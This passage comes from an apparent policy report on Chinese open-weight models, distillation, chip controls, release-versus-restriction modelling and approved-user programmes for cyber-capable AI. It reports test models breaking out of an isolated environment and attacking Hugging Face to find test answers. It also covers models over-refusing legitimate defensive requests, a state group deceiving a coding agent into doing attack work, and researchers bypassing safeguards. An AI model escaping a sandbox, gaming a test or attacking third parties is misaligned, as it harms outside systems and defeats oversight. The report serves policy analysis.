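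An intelligence service would also need people who can connect the model to its tools, choose targets and check the results. Nobody outside such a service has measured how long that takes, and a test on a simulated network gives little evidence of it. As TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out, K3's one completed attack does not establish how reliably it could attack a real company, whose staff might notice and respond.

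For some purposes, though, an attacker needs much less than a frontier model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla, the browser's maker, publishes the code of its security fixes before the updated version reaches users. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to find the flaws and built attacks that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious page. It did this for six recent releases with about $1,000 of computing power, despite being six or seven months behind on an index.

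The analyst firm RedMonk, as summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), argues that the important question is whether a model is good enough for the job. It takes the closed models of November 2025 as its threshold for general use and thinks open models crossed it between April and July 2026. Similarly, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Yet R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's index and K3 was 95 days behind, so the index hardly reflects the change that mattered most to users.

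### How much does distillation help?

If distillation produced most of the Chinese progress, blocking it would be a powerful restriction. Anthropic says distillation lets competitors acquire abilities with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them independently. Meserole blames it for part of the lost lead, and IAPS thinks the Chinese companies' position is "likely assisted" by it.

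Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, doubted this in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written when Anthropic made its February accusations. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but the much larger volume that MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that already has basic abilities. For comparison, Lambert's team had used about 20 billion tokens of examples at that stage for its Olmo 3 model, and thought ten times as much would be reasonable.

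Lambert gave two reasons why even large volumes of another model's outputs may help less than they seem to. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly makes the student worse, so using them well is a research problem. The best models also now depend on reinforcement learning, in which the student must generate its own attempts at each problem. Those attempts take most of the computing power, and another model's answers cannot replace them. Lambert concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor and that its effect would be hard to express in months.

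The first part of that judgement is out of date, because Lambert was looking at 16 million exchanges and Anthropic has since counted about 190 million. At Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is 1.9 to 4.75 trillion tokens, at least nine times the amount Lambert thought reasonable for Olmo 3. The argument about reinforcement learning does not depend on volume and still holds.

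Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek took far less from Claude than MiniMax did, yet makes some of China's strongest models. This suggests that distillation is not what separates good Chinese developers from mediocre ones. Anthropic later counted over 12 million DeepSeek exchanges, but that does not undermine the argument, because they date from July and DeepSeek V4 had appeared in April. However, the comparison covers only Claude, and OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of copying its models as well. Sokhansanj concludes that nobody knows enough, and that CAISI should study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities and whether existing open models would give the same help.

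*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says that stopping distillation attacks "will slow, not stop, Chinese progress". This judgement deserves some weight because Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, wants the government to sanction the companies responsible. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and says Moonshot developed its agent-swarm technique at home. Moonshot has told Chinese media that K3's gains came from its architecture, not from distillation.

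The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does much worse on hacking than one would expect from its general scores. That is plausible, since a student model learns only from the outputs its developer collects, and closed models refuse or filter many requests to build attacks. If so, distillation passes on ordinary coding skill more easily than the abilities governments worry about most. But GLM-5.3 showed strong hacking ability a month later, so Chinese companies can overcome this weakness, whatever caused it.

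### Chip controls and the delays of November 2026

If distillation hardly mattered, better defences against it would hardly delay anyone. Late 2026 offered a test of this. Anthropic described new defences in October, and American companies have also made it harder to see a model's chain of thought, the working it produces before an answer, which is especially useful for training. DeepSeek was among the companies struggling with this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

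On 26 November Reuters reported that Zhipu had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. According to The Business Times, which carried the story, one of Reuters' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026), relaying the same report, says that Moonshot responded to the safeguards by distilling models from Google and Meta, because training data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder to get. The defences therefore slowed Moonshot without stopping its distillation, and a company with weaker defences than its rivals can expect distillers to turn to its models.

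Chip controls are the older restriction and probably the stronger one. In 2025 the chip shortage hurt companies most when they tried to run their models for customers. A few days after releasing Kimi K2 that July, Moonshot admitted that it was very slow, and Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes usage limits and dropped connections across the industry. Publishing the weights was partly a way around the problem, because foreign hosts with Nvidia chips could run the models instead.

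Several Chinese companies trained models on Nvidia chips rented in other countries, which the export rules did not prevent. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close that gap by requiring a licence when an overseas data centre provides large amounts of advanced computing power to a company headquartered in China. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) gives the threshold as the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and says the rule also tightens licensing for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The 64 accelerators that run one copy of K3 fall well below that threshold, so the rule restricts training new models far more than using existing ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's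 *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent abroad. It has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If it loses all its overseas computing power, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more, because the computing power available within China could not make up the loss. One source expected its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. The rule could also delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

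A longer interval between releases matters because an open model's lag is shortest on the day it appears and grows until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If flagships arrived three months behind and six months apart, the lag would average six months. If they arrived twelve months apart, it would average nine, the upper end of the estimate in Tom's Hardware. These averages assume that no other release fills the gap, but one often does. Three days before the Reuters story, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

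The evidence for these delays comes from a few anonymous people close to the companies, and the figure for Moonshot is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off. Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Still, companies would normally prefer to hide such setbacks, and the data centres' behaviour fits the sources' account. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has spare capacity.

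Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation affect post-training and so delay the smaller updates between flagships, while limits on rented chips affect pretraining, the very large computation that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant, added that the effect will vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, but Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to processors from the Chinese company Huawei. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those processors can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to Chinese chips could eventually make the industry less vulnerable to such restrictions.

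## When does withholding a model delay defenders more than attackers?

A rule that slows a Chinese laboratory by six months may still do harm if it makes hospitals and software maintainers wait longer than that for the same tool. Step 3 of the argument, that restriction falls mainly on compliant users, is largely a claim about who waits longer. Commey built a small mathematical model of that claim. The inputs are guesses, but working through the model shows what a person has to believe about attackers and defenders for the conclusion to follow.

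### Two waiting times

Commey considers a developer that keeps a model useful for both attack and defence behind its own service. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a well-funded criminal group, look for a substitute, and so do the many maintainers and organisations that defend software. Because the length of each search is uncertain, Commey gives each group a constant yearly rate of success, λS for the adversaries and λD for the defenders. The average wait is 1/λ years. With the baseline values λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

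Each rate is the sum of the rates for separate routes, such as theft, distillation and foreign releases. Closing one route lowers the total only by that route's rate. If distillation made up 0.25 of the adversaries' 0.95, blocking it completely would lower their rate to 0.70, and they would wait as long as the defenders.

Access today is worth more than access in three years, so Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. Access a year from now then counts for about 70% as much as access today. A group that had the model for ever from the first day would accumulate 1/ρ, or about 2.86 discounted years, and a group that finds a substitute after T years accumulates e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all possible waits gives the discounted access a group can expect under restriction:

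A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 discounted years, for adversaries and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90, for defenders. Adversaries therefore get 0.18 more discounted years of access, or roughly 67 days. Because A always rises with λ, restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders on average exactly when λS > λD, whatever the discount rate. At the baseline rates, defenders still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

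The size of the gap depends on how many routes the two groups share. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, a spy agency and a volunteer maintainer can download it on the same day, so that route adds equally to both groups' rates. The difference comes from routes that only one group will use, mainly theft and false accounts. Commey's baseline waits both exceed a year, but AISI puts open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Suppose defenders depend on open-weight releases alone and get one after six months on average (λD = 2), while a state also has private routes that add 0.25 to its rate. The state's advantage then falls from about 67 days to about 15. Defenders who lack the hardware for a large open model would wait longer, and the gap would widen again.

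### What a release adds, and to whom

A government deciding about one model may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now, than about the whole discounted future. Publishing the model today makes a group better off on that date only if the group would not otherwise have found a substitute by then, in which case it gains the whole capability. Without release, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so release adds an expected q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to that group. The table sets q to 1 for every group and t to one year.

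| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Discounted access under restriction | Capability that release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 2.09 years | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 1.43 years | 1.90 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other route | no substitute | none | nearly 1 |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do, which is the result its supporters need. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, because the restriction was the only thing stopping them.

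Commey weights each group by the good or harm it does with a unit of capability, then adds a penalty because published model weights can't be recalled. Suppose defenders prevent as much harm per unit of capability as sophisticated adversaries cause. Release then has a surplus of 0.50 − 0.39, or 0.11. That surplus disappears, even before the penalty for irreversibility, if all the opportunistic attackers together do an eighth as much harm per unit as the sophisticated ones.

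Opportunists can also download foreign open-weight models. If a good public substitute arrives after six months on average, releasing the American model adds only about 0.14 of its capability to what they have at one year. Defenders who rely on the same substitutes would also gain only 0.14. Frequent foreign releases therefore reduce both the harm from withholding a model and the harm from releasing it, and most of either harm occurs in the months before the substitute appears.

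The effect of release also depends on how much use each side gets from the model. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (0.95), and release adds 0.43 to adversaries' capability and 0.47 to defenders'. That small advantage disappears if adversaries get about 1.3 times as much use from the model as defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, and release helps adversaries more, by 0.68 to 0.61. In another, defenders find substitutes faster, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. Large companies with vetted access to closed models may well be in the same position as those defenders.

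Attackers may get more use than defenders from the same model, at least in cybersecurity. Zhang points out that an attacker needs one working exploit, while a defender must cover every weakness. AI tools are also too unreliable for defenders to fully trust inside the systems that attackers most want to reach. In an early poll that Zhang cites, experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. However, thousands of independent maintainers know their own code and can protect software that no central team would look at. Commey includes this effect as a bonus for broad participation, and a larger bonus favours release.

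### The threshold, and the state that already has a substitute

The argument about determined states implies that restriction stops being worthwhile once a state can find a substitute quickly enough. Commey derives that point for a simplified case in which harm is proportional to capability. Start with a state that has no other route at all (λS = 0), and suppose that controlled access beats release there by some margin. As λS rises, control protects less and the margin shrinks. Let θ be the starting margin as a fraction of all the harm the state would do if it had the model from the first day. Release overtakes control when λS passes

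λS* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

If θ is one half, the threshold is 0.35, so control is worthwhile only if it keeps the state waiting at least almost three years on average. If θ is 0.9, the threshold is 3.15, and control is worthwhile unless the state's average wait is under four months. If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and control is better than release however quickly the state finds a substitute. There is also no threshold if release is better even against a state that cannot find a substitute.

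Two people can therefore agree that a state will match a model within six months and still disagree about releasing it. If the average wait is six months, release is better when θ is below about 0.85. θ depends on misuse by everyone else, the downside of being unable to undo a release, and how much defenders would gain, but not on how quickly the state catches up.

The extreme case is a state that already holds an adequate substitute. Its capability is then the same under both policies and drops out of the comparison. Open release with safeguards beats controlled access if

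Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

Here Δb is the yearly gain in general benefits such as privacy and competition, Δh is the yearly harm that defenders prevent because they have the model, Δm is the added yearly harm from opportunistic misuse, and ΔI is the one-time loss from publishing something that nobody can withdraw. With Commey's baseline values, Δb is 0.26, Δm is 0.21 and ρΔI is 0.13, so release is better if defenders prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year. The baseline value of Δh is about 0.38, well above that threshold.

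Even if the sceptics are right that restriction doesn't delay a determined state, it can still be the better choice if opportunistic misuse does enough harm. That harm would have to be about 2.4 times its baseline value, compared with about 1.6 times if restriction delays the state by the usual year.

The condition is also hard to meet. Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best American models at building exploits, so a state that had only K3 in July 2026 would still have gained something from a leading closed model.

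### Four release policies compared

Commey's fuller model compares four policies, and harm in it rises disproportionately as the gap between attackers and defenders widens. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the model on its own service, and defensive use has only 18% of the reach it would have under open release. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early, which raises that figure to 48%, and the developer later publishes a version with safeguards. The head start works only if those defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights at once, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions.

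Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip out the safeguards, so they gain equally from immediate release with or without them. In the baseline case, the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%.

Commey tested how the ranking changes by spreading 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs evenly over chosen ranges and recording which policy scored best for each. The scores in the table have no natural unit, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

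| Policy | Score at baseline | Best policy, reference ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In the baseline case, the best window lasts 1.72 years. This is close to the two-year maximum that Commey set, so it isn't a recommendation about length.

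The 43.6% is the share of design points at which open release with safeguards is best, not the probability that it is the right policy. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the design. With the same equations, controlled access is best at 7.7% of points under narrow ranges and 32.3% under wide ones, where it nearly ties for first place. Many of the margins are also small. In the reference ranges, the defender-first window is best at 642 points, but by less than 0.01 at 118 of them.

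Within the reference ranges, controlled access is the best policy at 25.3% of points in the quarter where adversaries find substitutes most slowly and at 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. That share rises from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse increases across its range. In this model, then, harm done by people with no other route affects the case for control about three times as much as how quickly a determined state finds substitutes, the factor that dominates the public debate. The share of points where controlled access is best also falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as Commey scales up the benefits of openness. The share where open release with safeguards is best rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as broad participation makes defenders more productive.

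Some of the result follows from the assumptions. At the baseline, every form of release brings larger everyday benefits than control, and Commey calls this ordering the most consequential structural assumption in the model. Another assumption favors controlled access. The baseline penalizes open release for irreversibility but does not penalize controlled access for the risk that the provider suffers a breach, fails or falls under political control. When Commey varies that risk, the share of controlled access falls from 25.8% to 12.7%.

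Defenders and attackers both need time to put a published model to effective use. Given that delay, immediate release with safeguards is better than giving defenders access first only if defenders can use the model effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries can. Even if both sides can download it on the same day, the side with more staff and hardware can still have an advantage.

### What somebody would have to measure

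Commey describes all the inputs as illustrative. Estimating them for a real release would require six things that nobody has yet measured:

- how long sophisticated actors need to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders need to get one that they may legally use, and what it costs them
- how long it takes to turn access into tested, working protection
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
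- how much extra defensive work broad participation produces, and how cheaply each side turns capability into attack or protection
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an override takes, and whether sensitive data can stay inside the defender's own systems

Any estimate for "sophisticated actors" also needs a definition of them. Zhang proposes that reviewers write down an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon before testing a model. A ministry with ten years and a criminal group with three months should then get separate values of λS.

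AISI's figures give some idea of what a defender would pay to use a substitute model. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, so its lower price per run does not necessarily mean a lower price per success. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the open model was still much cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

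AISI did not buy computing for the open models from their developers, so real costs may differ, and the figures leave out staff, hardware and the work of fixing what a model finds. Price per token can also mislead. Ben Thompson notes in Stratechery that Kimi K3 costs half as much per output token as OpenAI's Sol but reportedly uses far more tokens. In any case, no state would hesitate over $85, so cheap open models hardly change λS. They help volunteers without a budget and opportunistic attackers, so they both speed up defenders and increase misuse.

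The best evidence on whether access to a model helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing. Through the project, Anthropic gave twelve large American organisations, including itself, early access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these organisations and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access disclosed about 120% more flaws, or 36 more per firm each month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The increase began in March, when the partners had been using the model for only a few weeks, which suggests that well-resourced defenders can get results from access quickly.

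It is less clear whether this reduced attacks. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change, so much of the fall came from more flaws being disclosed. Mosk interprets this to mean that the model found flaws attackers had not yet found, and that the benefit of fixing them would be preventing future attacks, which cannot be observed directly.

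The speed of repairs may also limit defenders. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Mosk cannot observe whether users installed the patches.

The study covers some of the richest defenders in the world, so it is a poor guide to a volunteer's λD. It has one finding about people without access, the independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software in return for rewards. Those who had worked only on code from the firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere, as they moved to code that the model had not reached.

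*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models in the study refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 34.3% of those to analyse malware and 43.8% of those to help make a system harder to attack. Students who said they were authorised defenders had a larger share of their requests refused than those who did not, 21.8% against 11.6%, possibly because attackers often make the same claim.

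These rates are out of date because the models are from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. They also did not measure how many harmful requests the same safeguards stopped, which anyone weighing the trade-off would need to know. But the method would work on current models, and a provider could run it before each release. The models refused no requests to analyse logs in the competition, but two years later hosted models blocked log analysis at Hugging Face because the logs contained real attack commands and exploit code.

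### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker was a system of AI agents that took thousands of actions from short-lived computing environments. It used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software and run its own code. It then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

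Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that when the staff tried to analyze the logs with Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable, the models' safeguards led them to refuse "a large part of that work". Using GLM-5.2 on their own machines, the staff finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company's systems.

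For the first few days nobody outside OpenAI knew who had attacked, and people drew sweeping conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without difficulty. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, said that attackers do not respect guardrails and that open source is the fastest way to equip defenders. Thompson concluded that American companies now depend on China for their defences, and blamed the Trump administration's directives for keeping defenders from using Fable and Sol for security work.

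On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. During an internal test of hacking ability, they broke out of the environment meant to isolate them from the internet and searched Hugging Face's datasets for the test's answers. A week later, OpenAI (2026) said the pre-release model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to publish. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, from August, says that an internal-only research model was the main driver of the attack and that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

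The case does not support step 2 of the argument. No state was involved, and nobody had stolen, copied or downloaded a model to get around a rule. The attack came from a closed American model whose developer had deliberately loosened its safeguards for a test. If anything, the case is a warning about running strong models without safeguards.

The case does support part of step 3. The best hosted models were capable of the necessary work, but their safeguards prevented a legitimate defender from using them for it during an emergency. GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months before the attack. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to reconstruct an intrusion from logs, so it was what Commey calls an adequate substitute for this task.

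It also arrived quickly, because Zhipu had published GLM-5.2 in mid-June and Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run it. λD for this defender on this task was therefore very high. The restriction forced the company to change tools but probably did not delay it for long. A hospital with two IT staff and no suitable processors might have been stuck, and step 3 matters most for defenders like that. One incident at a specialist AI company is not enough to estimate how long they would wait.

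There is also no controlled comparison. As Commey notes, nobody has reported running the same logs through a hosted model that would analyse them, and the public accounts leave out how often requests were refused, how long an override would have taken and how much difference GLM-5.2 itself made. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* nevertheless refers to the "superiority" of open-weight systems for defensive work. The episode shows that the open model was usable, but Opus or Fable might have done the analysis better if their safeguards had allowed it.

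Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run on their own machines. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Commey suggests two ways to give responders access without a general release. Operators of critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model on their own systems, or a provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode that it authorises case by case, with isolated workspaces, tamper-evident logs and a review afterwards. Hugging Face had neither arrangement in July, and its staff had a model to fall back on because Zhipu had published one a month earlier.

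## Do lists of approved users work?

During the July break-in, Hugging Face needed a strong model whose provider already knew who its staff were. An approved-user list meets that need. The provider checks a person or organisation in advance, lifts some restrictions for that user alone, and continues to monitor their use. If lists work, restricting everyone else does little harm to defenders, and step 3 of the argument is much weaker even if nobody publishes weights. American companies and the US government tried several versions of such lists between April and December 2026.

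### How a list operates

The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in place since October, has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply, including volunteers who maintain open-source software, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access covers writing exploits and attacking systems whose owners have agreed to a test. It is open only to organisations, for at most 75 users, and a testing firm must show evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for a published vulnerability. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

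Approval loosens the filters on hacking requests but not others, such as those on biology. Anthropic still forbids extortion, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks at every tier. By default it retains members' data so that it can investigate misuse. Members may work only on their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. They must also replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

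OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how its models respond to a request for a working exploit for a published flaw, which a defender might want in order to check a fix. GPT-5.5 refuses an ordinary user but writes the exploit for a verified one. If the verified user then asks it to run the exploit against a live server, GPT-5.5 declines. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, runs the exploit. OpenAI intended this version to be more willing to help with hacking than GPT-5.5, but not much better at it. Anthropic's first list of approved users, for Mythos Preview, was stricter, because nobody outside it could use the model.

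The argument for checking identity is that a filter can assess only what users type, and users can lie. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025. The group claimed to be running defensive security tests, and Anthropic's coding agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. That lie took almost no effort compared with registering a company, earning an accreditation and building a record of published research, though a state could do all three or recruit someone who already has these credentials.

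A list of approved users covers only accounts on the developer's own service. It doesn't stop a state from using stolen weights or a good enough open-weight model, so it can restrict only one of the routes in step 2.

### From Glasswing to government approval

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) commits up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose organisations by how much damage a successful attack on their code could do, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI had opened its limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, and at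 this stage both companies chose the members.

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a part in the choice. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners with the government. The order does not create a mandatory licence. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

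The voluntary arrangement lasted ten days before the government used compulsion. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, wherever they lived. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

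A report from Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were right, the order withheld capabilities that a Chinese model already offered.

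On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The public had been without Fable for almost three weeks, and the approved partners had been without Mythos 5 for two. In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for testing. Anthropic also added a filter that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

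OpenAI faced a similar restriction in the same week. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, from the Substack newsletter thezvi, quotes a report from The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. He called this "not our preferred long term model". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes a public statement from 26 June by a developer it does not name, evidently OpenAI, about a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The developer called this a short-term step. By late November GPT-5.6 Sol was an ordinary product with standard safeguards.

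The government's role broadened in July, when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives AI-assisted reports of software flaws and passes them to the defenders who need them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this. By September, companies badly wanted to join the trusted partner programme, but outsiders could not find out how it worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

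The companies' own lists have since become more open. On 6 October Anthropic introduced its three tiers and moved existing Glasswing members into the highest one. Every tier includes the current Mythos models, with more of the filters left on in the lower tiers. About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview in April, and by October individual researchers could apply to use its successors with a passport and a plausible description of their work.

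### Company lists and government lists

| | Anthropic, since October | OpenAI's Daybreak | Government's trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI; CNBC reported government approval in July | Commerce Department in June; the White House and the developer later |
| Who can join | individuals and organisations | individuals and organisations (Blue); organisations only (Red) | organisations, on unpublished criteria |
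| What members get | Mythos models and fewer blocked requests | fewer refusals, and specialised models for Red | models that others cannot yet use |
| Published rules on evidence | detailed | general | none |

Governments have two advantages over companies in deciding which users to approve. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign service, which a company checking business registrations would probably miss. A government can also hold all developers to one standard, so that an applicant rejected by one company cannot simply try another.

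The June order showed the disadvantages. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., took effect immediately and gave no specific details of the concern. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three of its own advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, say that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department the power it seemed to assume it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

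*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American approach with European law. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand information and evaluate models under published articles of the law. In the United States, the threshold is classified and the government sees the model before anyone else. The paper objects that outsiders cannot see who sets the tiers, by what criteria, or how to contest a refusal. It does not object to government access in itself.

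*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a third gatekeeper, an independent body such as a national AI safety institute. Developers would declare what a system is for and supply evidence that it is safe, and the body would assign the system to a tier and audit their claims. It would have less commercial interest than a company and, unlike the White House programme, would work from published criteria. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might be the ideal place for work like Glasswing. But an institute would need staff who could judge applications in days, and it would probably still depend on the intelligence agencies to spot a well-disguised foreign service.

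### What the listed defenders achieved

Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed for many years. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic reported these flaws, and the maintainers have fixed them. The partners' early discovery of more than 10,000 serious flaws and Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms support the same conclusion.

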